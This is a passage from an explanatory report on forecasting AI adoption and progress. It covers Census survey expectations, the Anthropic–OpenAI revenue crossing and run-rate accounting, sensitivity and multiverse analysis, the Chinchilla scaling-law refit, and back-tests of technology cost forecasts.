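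The forecast implied by Apollo's title did badly. AI use among firms with at least 250 employees, which had supposedly begun to fall, rose under the new question from around 30 per cent in February 2026 to 40.7 per cent in October. The change of question makes it impossible to tell exactly when growth resumed, or whether it ever stopped. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* reports that from December 2025 to May 2026 use rose among firms with 20 or more employees, while the change among smaller firms was not statistically significant.

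The old series also misled some researchers about the level of adoption. According to the St. Louis Fed, several early papers took the low Census figures as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms. That conclusion is weaker now, because the figures were low partly due to the narrow question, but it isn't refuted, since three quarters of American firms still don't report using AI.

### Firms' own forecasts

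The Census Bureau also asks each business whether it expects to use AI during the next six months. The answers are forecasts by the people who will make the decision, and the bureau's later surveys can be used to check them. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels compared expected with actual use for 2023 to 2026. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to expectations.

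TechInformed, a technology news site, gives some of the paper's figures. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 per cent. A forecast of no change would have been about as accurate. In the fourth quarter of 2025, over 20 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Kent Applied's biweekly figures average slightly less for that quarter, about 20.4 per cent. The firms' expectations were clearly more accurate than a forecast of no change, which would have been about 17.5 per cent.

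Allen found that the share of firms planning to use AI was also a good forecast of actual use in the first half of 2025. At the start of the year, around 9 per cent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the actual share at the end of June was in line with that.

On average, firms' expectations came within two percentage points of actual use, according to *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' summary of the paper. An error of that size is more serious when 5 per cent of firms use AI than when a fifth do. Accuracy also varied greatly between industries. In late 2025, firms in finance and in professional services, two of the heaviest users, still expected less growth than they later reported. Accurate national figures don't mean that individual firms predict well, because a firm that drops its plans can cancel out another that adopts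 AI unexpectedly.

Firms' latest forecasts of their own AI use look too low. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months never exceeded 23 per cent, but actual use had reached 24.6 per cent by early October. The forecasts were off by slightly more than the difference between these figures, because the two questions cover different periods. The forecast includes any firm that expects to use AI at some point in six months, while actual use includes only firms that used it in a particular fortnight, so the forecast should be slightly higher than the later result.

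Some of these forecasts have no matching result because of changes to the question. Firms that answered between April and September 2025 predicted their use of AI in producing goods or services, but six months later the bureau was asking about something else. Forecasts made since April 2026 have the same problem with "Super Intelligence", although they can still be roughly checked if the new name has changed few firms' answers.

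## Forecasting AI adoption from company revenue and user numbers

Surveys like the Census Bureau's count the firms that use AI, while AI companies' revenue shows how much customers pay for it. New revenue figures come out every few weeks, mostly as run rates, which scale a recent period's revenue up to a year. On 19 February 2026, Epoch AI used run rates to forecast that Anthropic could pass OpenAI in annualised revenue by mid-2026. Anthropic probably did so in late March.

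### Where two trend lines cross

Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue, starting each series on the date the company first reported $1 billion. OpenAI's revenue had grown 3.4-fold a year (90 per cent interval 3.3 to 3.6) and Anthropic's had grown tenfold (8 to 12). The two trends crossed in August 2026 at about $43 billion, with an interval for the date of February 2026 to April 2027.

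The date depends on the ratio of the two growth rates. If OpenAI's revenue is R times Anthropic's, and the companies grow by factors of gO and gA a year, the lines cross after T years, where

T = log(R) / log(gA / gO)

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion and Anthropic's was about $9 billion, a ratio of about 2.2. If Anthropic's revenue grows tenfold a year and OpenAI's grows 3.4-fold, Anthropic catches up in nine months, slightly later than when Epoch AI's fitted lines cross. If Anthropic's revenue grows sevenfold a year instead, catching up takes 13 months.

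Epoch AI had some reason to consider the sevenfold rate, because a trend line for Anthropic with a bend in July 2025 fitted somewhat better than a straight one, by a likelihood ratio of 7 to 1. Anthropic's revenue grew sevenfold a year after the bend, and at that rate it would instead pass OpenAI's in December 2026. According to reports that Epoch AI cites, both companies expected slower growth in 2026, with OpenAI budgeting for 2.2-fold and Anthropic for fourfold at most. At those rates, the formula gives a wait of 16 months.

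Epoch AI also noted that such high growth rates often fall as companies get bigger, that most of its figures came from the press, and that its intervals covered only statistical noise. In its newsletter, it called extrapolating recent trends an "aggressive" way to forecast revenue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reached a similar forecast without a trend line, telling a journalist in December 2025 that Anthropic passing OpenAI within a year was perhaps the most likely outcome (Fortune, 2026).

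### What a run rate measures

Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees, according to its share prospectus, as cited in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). An extra $100 million of usage in those 28 days therefore adds $1.3 billion to the run rate, even if customers never repeat it. Anthropic cautions in the prospectus that the figure is not a forecast, that holidays can affect it, and that nobody has independently verified it.

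A run rate can differ a lot from the revenue a company books. Anthropic's revenue for July to September 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $67.8 billion annualized. Its run rate was $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later. For a growing company, a run rate based on the latest four weeks will nearly always be higher than one based on the past three months.

### When Anthropic passed OpenAI

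The table shows the run rates that the companies announced or journalists reported, with each company using its own accounting method.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | about $20 billion |
| End of February to early March 2026 | $19 billion | over $25 billion |
| 6 April | over $30 billion | not available |
| May | over $47 billion | not available |
| End of July to mid-August | over $65 billion | over $40 billion |
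| End of September to early October | about $71 billion | $50 billion |
| End of October | about $81 billion | not available |

Willison (2026) collected Anthropic's announcements up to May, and Channel Insider's *Anthropic Widens Lead Over OpenAI as Revenue Run Rate Hits $65 Billion* (2026) reports the July figure. In April, Muppidi, of the news site The Information, wrote that Anthropic had probably already passed OpenAI. The figures on either side of that date suggest that Anthropic did so in late March, at a little over $25 billion. That is within Epoch AI's interval, but about five months before its central date and well below the $43 billion it expected.

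Nearly all of the error came from the Anthropic forecast. The OpenAI forecast extended one revenue series at one growth rate, and it closely matched the reported figures. Starting from $20 billion, 3.4-fold annual growth gives about $43 billion in mid-August and $50 billion at the end of September. OpenAI's reported run rates at those times were over $40 billion and $50 billion.

### The report of $70 billion

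That conclusion looked less certain in late September, when *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* puts Anthropic's at about $71 billion on 30 September, so the two would have been almost level. The OpenAI figure was corrected nine days after the first report. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that OpenAI's own figure was $50 billion, and that the $70 billion came from information given to investors who wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic using Anthropic's method.

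Anthropic and OpenAI record revenue differently for some sales through partners such as cloud providers. Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service and the provider keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while OpenAI, for certain partner sales, records only the $80 it receives. Both methods comply with American accounting rules.

Putting the two OpenAI figures into one series would be the same mistake as ignoring the Census Bureau's change of question, because the figures were calculated by different methods. Revenue would appear to double every two months, rising from $40 billion in mid-August to $70 billion in late September. By OpenAI's own method, it rose to $50 billion over that period, a rate that would double it about every five months.

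Revenue booked in each quarter is better evidence than run rates for deciding which company was ahead. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives OpenAI's revenue for the latest quarter. Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering* gives its growth in the last two quarters, so the earlier figures can be calculated. The last column below raises OpenAI's revenue by 40 per cent, the increase from $50 billion to $70 billion, to approximate Anthropic's method.

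| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI, own method | OpenAI, raised by 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | about $5.7 billion | about $8.0 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion | about $9.4 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $10 billion | about $14 billion |

Anthropic moved ahead in the second quarter under either method. The adjustment probably favors OpenAI too much in the earlier quarters. CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says* reports that OpenAI's sales to businesses more than doubled after July, so partner sales were presumably a smaller share of its revenue before then.

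The forecast correctly predicted that Anthropic would pass OpenAI by mid-2026, but it was less accurate about what followed. At Epoch AI's growth rates, the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's would have almost tripled each year after that. But when both companies' revenue is counted the same way, Anthropic's lead had shrunk to almost nothing by the end of September.

The evidence is also weaker for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Anthropic's quarterly figures come from a regulatory filing, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November. The filing is still preliminary, however, and auditors normally examine only the annual accounts in such a document. OpenAI has put off any share listing until 2027, and its $10 billion figure comes from an unnamed person.

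### One quarter's growth scaled up to a year

In May 2026, the French technology site Clubic reported that Anthropic had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year, but that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter. That is roughly a tripling in three months, since 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 is 81. InterCapital, an investment site, left out the word "annualised" and reported Amodei as saying that the business grew 80-fold "in the first quarter alone", which would have taken the run rate from $9 billion to $720 billion by the end of March.

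Converting a quarter's growth to an annual rate means raising the growth factor to the fourth power, which magnifies any error in it. If the true factor was 2.7 or 3.3 instead of 3, a 10 per cent difference, the annual rate becomes 53-fold or 119-fold instead of 81-fold. The annual rate is also accurate only if whatever made the quarter unusual lasts all year. People are more likely to quote a quarter when its growth was exceptional, so growth in the next one will often be slower.

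Both companies' later results show how unstable these rates are. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third. If sustained for a year, those rates would multiply its revenue by 35 and 4.6 respectively. OpenAI's growth of 18 and about 50 per cent in the same quarters would multiply its revenue by 1.9 and about 5. A forecaster extrapolating from the second quarter would have expected Anthropic to pull far ahead of OpenAI, but one using the third would have expected OpenAI to catch up slowly.

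Growth rates measured over shorter periods are less reliable for forecasting. Anthropic's run rate rose by about 9 per cent in August and September combined, equivalent to 1.7-fold growth a year, and then by 14 per cent in October alone, equivalent to 4.7-fold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the weak third quarter mainly to unpopular models and stronger competition from OpenAI, mentioned claims that usage dips in those months, and expected growth to recover. Growth did recover in October, but one month is too little data to tell a seasonal rebound from the effect of a better product. Comparing the same quarter in two different years removes most seasonal effects, and by that measure Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold.

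The next table starts from $9 billion at the end of 2025 and applies five growth rates. Anthropic's actual run rate on 31 October was $81 billion, which is equivalent to growing 14-fold in a year.

| Source of the growth rate | Growth per year | Forecast for 31 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own revenue projection | 3.6x | $26 billion |
| Epoch AI's trend since July 2025 | 7x | $46 billion |
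| Epoch AI's full trend | 10x | $61 billion |
| Anthropic's capacity plan | 10x | $61 billion |
| First quarter of 2026, scaled up | 80x | $350 billion |

The tenfold rate gave the closest forecast, about 25% too low. Annualising the latest quarter's growth gave a forecast more than four times too high, even though it used the newest information. A second year of growth at that rate would have taken Anthropic's revenue to $58 trillion, about half the world GDP figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The company's own projection was the furthest below the outcome. In mid-December it expected a run rate of $32 billion by the end of 2026, but it had almost reached that by early April. Managers may have reasons to give investors a figure they are confident of beating.

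Epoch AI's trend since July 2025 also gave a worse forecast than its full trend. But for METR's time horizons, the short recent series gave the better forecast. Forecasters therefore can't rely on a simple rule about whether to prefer recent data.

Growth rates don't always fall as companies get larger. In August, Epoch AI (2026) calculated that the two companies' combined revenue had grown 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 7.5-fold a year in 2026. The companies calculate revenue differently, but this affects the combined total of $105 billion much more than the acceleration.

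### ChatGPT's billion weekly users

User numbers don't have the accounting problem. In July 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT.com reported that ChatGPT was approaching a billion weekly users, about seven months later than OpenAI had planned. The number of users may still have been close to the target on the planned date, because a small shortfall can cause a long delay when growth is slow. For example, a service that grows by 2 per cent a month and is 13 per cent short of its target on the planned date will reach it seven months late. If the service were growing tenfold a year, the same shortfall would delay it by about three weeks. Errors in dates are therefore a poor way to compare forecasts of fast-growing and slow-growing quantities.

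OpenAI's annualized revenue roughly doubled between the end of 2025 and August 2026, according to Bloomberg figures in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026). A forecaster tracking revenue would have concluded that adoption was on schedule or ahead, even though progress toward the user target suggested a delay. Revenue and user numbers can diverge because most ChatGPT users don't pay, and because a company can spend heavily on AI for its programmers without adding many users.

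### Revenue and adoption

Revenue depends on price as well as use. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52 per cent instead of 47. If prices fall quickly enough, use of AI can rise while revenue does not grow.

Much of Anthropic's growth also came from customers who had already adopted its products. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, its net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Total revenue over the past 12 months had grown about 13-fold, so those customers would account for roughly 70 per cent of that revenue. By comparison, the share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI grew only 1.4-fold between November 2025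 and October 2026.

A few large customers can also shift total revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* attributes about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to the five largest customers, and some of them could cut their spending at short notice because Anthropic mostly charges by use. Mint reports that another 5 to 7 per cent, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers who broke Anthropic's terms of service, probably including rival developers training models on Claude's answers. When a firm switches from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic's revenue rises even though no new firm has adopted AI. The crossing that Epoch AI forecast is therefore better evidence about the two companies' market shares than about how widely people use AI.

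## Testing how much a forecast depends on its assumptions

When Epoch AI assumed that Anthropic's revenue would grow sevenfold a year instead of tenfold, its forecast of when Anthropic would pass OpenAI moved from August to December 2026. This is the simplest kind of sensitivity analysis. Sensitivity analysis measures how far a forecast moves when its inputs or assumptions change. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, distinguish it from uncertainty analysis, which estimates how widely the results could vary. They recommend doing both, since an input that causes most of the uncertainty matters little if the uncertainty is small.

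### From one input to all of them

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how long a quantity will take to reach a target:

T = D · k

Here D is the doubling time and k is the number of doublings needed. The forecaster's estimate of D has a mean of 4 months and a standard deviation of 1 month, and the estimate of k has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. The table shows the wait in months when each input is at its mean or one standard deviation away from it.

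| | k = 4 | k = 6 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 3 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| D = 4 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| D = 5 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

A forecaster who changes one input at a time sees only the middle row and the middle column, and misses what statisticians call the interaction between D and k. Raising D alone adds 6 months and raising k alone adds 8, but raising both adds 16 rather than 14, because the two extra doublings also take longer.

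To change all the inputs together, forecasters usually run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation with random inputs, as the AI 2027 program did. This example is simple enough to work out by hand. If D and k are independent, the variance of the wait (the square of its standard deviation) is

Var(T) = 6² · 1² + 4² · 2² + 1² · 2² = 36 + 64 + 4 = 104

The standard deviation is therefore about 10 months. The first-order index divides this variance among the inputs:

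S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

Y is the forecast and X_i is one of its inputs. E[Y | X_i] is the average forecast when X_i is known and the other inputs still vary. For a known k, the average wait is 4k months. The variance of 4k is 64, so k explains 64/104, or about 62 per cent, of the variance in the forecast. D likewise explains about 35 per cent, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 4 per cent (the figures total 101 because of rounding).

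The forecaster should therefore study k next, unless D is much easier to study. Halving k's standard deviation would reduce the forecast's from 10.2 months to 7.3, while halving D's would reduce it only to 8.6. If k is uncertain because today's level is in doubt, the forecaster needs better measurements. But the doubt may be about the target, as it was for Lifland and Jurkovic, whose estimates of the time horizon required for a superhuman coder differed by more than six doublings. A clearer definition of the milestone would then help more than new data.

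The calculation also depends on D and k being independent, but they aren't if underestimating the newest AI model raises both. If D and k were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the variance would be 153 instead of 104.

### How one-at-a-time tests miss interactions

A forecaster can fill in the whole table for two inputs, but this soon becomes impractical with more inputs. Saltelli and colleagues picture all the possible combinations as a cube with one dimension for each input. One-at-a-time tests start at the centre and move towards the middle of each face, so they never leave the sphere that just fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube with three inputs but only about 0.25 per cent with ten, so the tests leave almost all the combinations unexplored.

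One-at-a-time tests are adequate for a linear model, because the effects of the inputs add up and untested combinations produce no surprises. But Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and could confirm that the model was linear in only 7 or 8 per cent of them. They found 57 papers that had used one-at-a-time tests on a nonlinear model, and another 125 in which the method or the linearity was unclear. The share of flawed papers is 65 per cent if the unclear ones count as flawed, 37 per cent if they are left out, and just over 20 per cent if they count as sound.

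Changing all the assumptions together also exposes programming mistakes, because it runs the model under conditions its author never tried. A critic found the error in the AI 2027 program in a similar way, by running it backwards to 2022.

### An AI forecast with six uncertain inputs

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applied these methods to whether AI research could start to accelerate itself with no extra computing hardware or human researchers. In Tadepalli's model, this requires two returns to be greater than one:

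efficiency return = e / g

capability return = (a · s · h) / ((1 − σ) · g)

The growth rates e, g and h enter the formulas as logarithms, but the table shows them as growth per year. The last column gives each input's first-order index.

| Input | Central value | Range | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| e, work an AI does per unit of compute | 2.5x | 1.5x to 7.5x | 45% |
| g, research staff | 2.4x | 1.9x to 3.2x | 11% |
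| a, how quickly research work thins out as tasks get longer | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
| σ, how easily one research task can replace another | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| s, share of time-horizon growth due to software | 46% | 31% to 71% | 1% |
| h, METR's time horizon | 6.9x | 4.8x to 10.6x | 0% |

At the central values, the efficiency return is 1.07 and the capability return is 3.45, so the acceleration happens. Setting either a or σ to the bottom of its range lowers the capability return to about 1.4, and the acceleration still happens. Setting both to the bottom lowers it to about 0.5 and prevents the acceleration, which testing them one at a time would not reveal.

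The acceleration happened in 49 per cent of 200,000 random draws. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't the probability of the acceleration, because the input ranges were chosen to span the published evidence. The draws are more useful for identifying efficiency progress as the thing to measure next. The acceleration never happened in the fifth of draws where that progress was slowest, and it happened in 85 per cent of the fifth where it was fastest.

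Even the 45 per cent understates the importance of efficiency. Learning all five other inputs would remove only 24 per cent of the variance. The remaining 76 per cent is efficiency's total index, which *The Role of Bifurcations in Parameter Estimation* (2026) defines as an input's own effect plus all its interactions with the others. Interactions between efficiency and the other inputs therefore account for 31 per cent of the variance, compared with 4 per cent in the doubling-time example.

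### Ranges and structures that are guesses

An index depends on the ranges the forecaster enters. If the standard deviation of D in the first example were 1.5 months instead of 1, D would explain 53 per cent of the variance and k 42 per cent, which would reverse the advice about what to study. Saltelli and colleagues cite the economist Edward Leamer's concern that analysts may adjust the input ranges to avoid an inconveniently wide range of results.

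Tadepalli's range for the growth of time horizons comes from METR's confidence interval for models released since 2023. METR's central estimates for the periods since 2019 and since 2024 both fall outside that range. The near-zero index therefore doesn't account for the choice of period, which is the largest source of disagreement about the trend. This omission probably matters little here, because even the slower rate since 2019 gives a capability return of about 2.3.

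Parameter tests can't detect a wrong structural assumption. The formula T = D · k assumes that every doubling takes equally long. If each takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, as in the disputed AI 2027 growth curve, the central estimate of the wait falls from 24 months to about 19. A forecaster who never varies the curve's shape will attribute none of the forecast's variance to it. Similarly, Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. If a shortage of that compute would hold back AI research, the 49 per cent figure is too high, but none of the six indices would show this.

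### Running every defensible specification

Researchers can also test a forecast by varying its structure. A specification is one complete set of choices about the data, the formula and the fitting method. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes a single published analysis as one path among many admissible ones. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every specification they consider reasonable and report all the results. In a related method, the specification curve, they sort the results by size and show which choices produced each one. Researchers have used multiverse analysis to estimate excess deaths. Like AI forecasts, those estimates depend on which earlier years researchers extrapolate from.

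The next table applies the idea to a forecast of how many days after February 2026 METR's time horizon will reach a working month. It combines three of METR's doubling times, two starting levels for Claude Opus 4.6 (with and without the public tasks) and two growth curves.

| First doubling takes | 12 hours, equal doublings | 12 hours, each 10% shorter | 7.2 hours, equal doublings | 7.2 hours, each 10% shorter |
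|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days | 337 | 292 | 402 | 337 |
| 130.8 days | 497 | 431 | 593 | 497 |
| 196.5 days | 747 | 648 | 891 | 747 |

The twelve dates run from November 2026 to July 2028. The doubling time changes the wait by a factor of 2.2, while the starting level and the curve each change it by less than a fifth. A reader given only the middle forecast of 497 days would not know how widely the dates vary or that the doubling time is the main cause.

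The share of specifications that give a result should not be treated as the probability of that result, because it depends on which specifications are included. The median also depends on this. Adding METR's older estimate of 108.9 days would move it from 497 to 463 days, although METR has since replaced the tasks used for that estimate. *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on how to display such analyses, reports that scholars tend to focus on the specifications themselves and argue against drawing conclusions from the collection of estimates. It cites a political science analysis with 3.6 billion specifications. Even much smaller sets are hard to present. The 960 combinations in *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) fill six charts.

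METR ran a small version of this test when it fitted about ten other curves to its data. A forecaster with limited time could try alternatives to the two or three choices that seem most open to dispute.

### Refitting the Chinchilla scaling law

Sometimes the weak point is the fitting itself. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's error from its size and training data. It became known as the Chinchilla law, after a model they trained to test it:

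error = E + A / N^α + B / M^β

N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the network, and M is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and used three methods to find the best balance between N and M. They concluded that both should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. This finding led Cotra to assume that a brain-sized network would need more data.

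Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the third method, which fits the formula directly. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. Their fit differed from the original, whose confidence intervals looked impossibly narrow. The best network size grows as compute raised to a power, for which Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455. The new interval was about 50 times as wide. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so matching the original width would require 2,500 times as many, or about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues probably made fewer than 500.

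One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed the cause. A fitting program adjusts parameters until further improvements become negligible. The team had averaged the errors over all the models instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped too early. It also stopped too early each time they resampled the data to calculate the interval. Because the parameters barely moved from their starting values, the resamples agreed closely, which made the estimates look precise.

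Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the power at 0.513, about three of their standard errors above the original estimate. If compute increases a thousandfold, the best network becomes 23 times larger under the original estimate and 35 times larger under the new one. The original paper had also rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to bias one term of the formula by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset.

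Correcting the fit did not change the practical advice. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but the corrected fit gave about 20, in line with the other two methods. That agreement is somewhat less reassuring because *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identified systematic biases in one of those two methods.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested how much the Chinchilla results depend on the network sizes used in the analysis. The sizes in the original paper differed by up to 15 per cent from those implied by its own technical details, but using either set barely changed the results. They then deliberately altered the sizes. Multiplying every size by the same number changed the best ratio of tokens to parameters, but the new ratio still held constant as compute grew. The ratio did change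 with compute when they added the same number to every size, because the addition is large for a small network and negligible for a large one. They concluded that the main results hold despite sizeable errors, though errors that affect small and large networks differently change the results most.

Models that fit the same data about equally well can give very different forecasts. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four real datasets, including Besiroglu and colleagues', and looked for other parameter values that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. They then extended these fits to 300 times the largest training compute in the data. The predictions of the compute needed to reach a given error differed by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the dataset. If training compute grows fivefold a year, those differences amount to 1.6 to 3.1 years of growth.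 Part of the spread arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit. But in an artificial dataset, predictions from two fits within 1 per cent of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore recommend reporting the range of predictions from all the near-best fits.

### The effect of one more AI model

An estimate can also depend on a single data point. In February 2026, a forum post estimated the time horizons of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 before METR published its own figures. The author combined scores from ten other tests into one measure of ability and related it to the horizons of eight models that METR had measured. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was much longer than the one for GPT-5.3 Codex, largely because Opus 4.6 had a high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

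Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro shortly afterwards. When the author added its scores, GPT-5.3 Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, even though neither model's test scores had changed. Gemini led both with 11 hours. The method estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so a high score counts for more when other models do poorly on the same test. Gemini also did very well on ARC-AGI-2, which lowered the test's estimated difficulty and made Opus 4.6's score count for less.

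The extra data did not necessarily improve the forecast. The new estimate for Opus 4.6 was below 11 hours, while METR's first published figure was about 14.5. But the reversal shows that the ranking was unreliable. A forecaster can check for this before publication by leaving out each model and each test in turn, which would have taken only 18 refits here. The author already knew that the first result depended heavily on ARC-AGI-2 and did not fully believe it.

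### What a published forecast should disclose

Besiroglu and colleagues had to read data off a chart because the original numbers weren't available, as is often the case. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 provided the underlying scores or saved models. METR publishes both its analysis code and its raw data, so outsiders can refit its curves.

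The table lists what others would need in order to run the tests described above on an AI forecast.

| What to publish | What others can then do |
|---|---|
| The data, with dates and reasons for any exclusions | Refit the forecast, or leave out one case at a time |
| The code, including starting values and stopping rules | Find mistakes like the one in the Chinchilla fit |
| Parameters without rounding | Reproduce the forecast exactly |
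| A range and a source for each input, marked as measured or judged | Replace a guess and recalculate the indices |
| Any assumed correlations between inputs | Check whether errors could add up |
| Every specification tried, including rejected ones | See whether the published result is typical |
| An exact definition of the milestone | Separate disagreement about the target from disagreement about growth |

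Some of these disclosures make a forecast look weaker. For example, METR states that most of the human times for its longest tasks are estimates, so critics can see where to look first. Even when forecasters publish this material, others may not use it. Sarma and colleagues recommend funding several institutions to test influential AI forecasting models, and say forecasters should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

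## Checking forecasts against later data and tracking their revisions

Publishing a forecast's data and code lets other people look for mistakes, but checking whether the method predicts well requires comparing its forecasts with outcomes. This can take decades for a long-range forecast, so researchers use back-tests, in which they fit the method only to data available at an earlier date and compare its forecast with what followed.

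Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, checked cost forecasts against later data for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and Japanese beer. For each possible starting year, they used only the latest six years of data available at that point to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check.

### How errors grow with distance

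Farmer and Lafond treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average change per year, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation σ. Each forecast started from the latest cost and continued the average of the last m yearly changes. Shocks are permanent in this model. If a shortage raises the cost this year, later costs start from the higher level, whereas a fitted trend line assumes that costs will return to the line.

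A forecast for τ years ahead has two sources of error. The τ shocks still to come have a combined variance of σ²τ. The estimated drift, an average of m changes, has a variance of σ²/m, and the forecaster applies it τ times, which multiplies that variance by τ². In the simple case, where the shocks are independent, the total is

error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The table shows the standard error, which is the square root of this variance, in multiples of σ.

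| Years ahead | 3 past changes | 6 past changes | 16 past changes | Drift known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

When the drift is estimated from six past changes, the forecast's standard error rises from 1.1σ one year ahead to 3.5σ six years ahead. At six years, future shocks and the error in the drift contribute equally, and beyond that the drift error contributes more.

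The cost of transistors fell by about 39 per cent a year on average, and the yearly changes had a standard deviation of 0.24 on the logarithmic scale. A six-year forecast based on six past changes would have a standard error of 0.83 on that scale, or a factor of 2.3. The forecast would still be useful, because the expected fall in cost over those six years is about 20-fold.

### How well the rule fitted

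The errors grew much as the rule predicts as forecasts looked further ahead, out to 20 years. But squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, even after Farmer and Lafond allowed for estimating σ from very few observations. They attribute this to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tended to follow another. When they added an autocorrelation parameter and set it to 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones at nearly every forecast length. However, they chose 0.63 because it gave that match, and the estimates from individual technologies averaged only 0.25, so the corrected rule still needs a test on new data.

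Forecasts based on longer histories were more accurate, with errors falling steadily as the number of past changes rose from 4 to 16, the longest window that enough of the series could support. METR's time horizons are an exception, because a short recent series gave better forecasts than the long one. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few of the series were long enough to test this.

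Farmer and Lafond's selection of technologies makes extrapolation look safer than it was. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. They chose using each technology's complete data series, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. They report that their basic results did not depend on which data they included, but someone picking a promising technology today can't know whether its costs will fall as those of solar panels did or rise as those of nuclear power did.

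A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared this method with Wright's law, which links falling costs to cumulative production instead of time. The two methods' errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases, and when one method was far off, the other usually was too.

### Applying the rule to AI

The rule is harder to use for AI because the series are short and irregular. With only four past changes, having to estimate σ triples the expected squared error when errors are measured in units of the estimated σ. With three or fewer, the formula that accounts for this doesn't work. The rule also assumes equal time steps, but developers release models at irregular intervals. Farmer and Lafond compensated for their short series by pooling 53 of them. An AI forecaster has far fewer series to pool, and the same surge of investment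 affects most of them.

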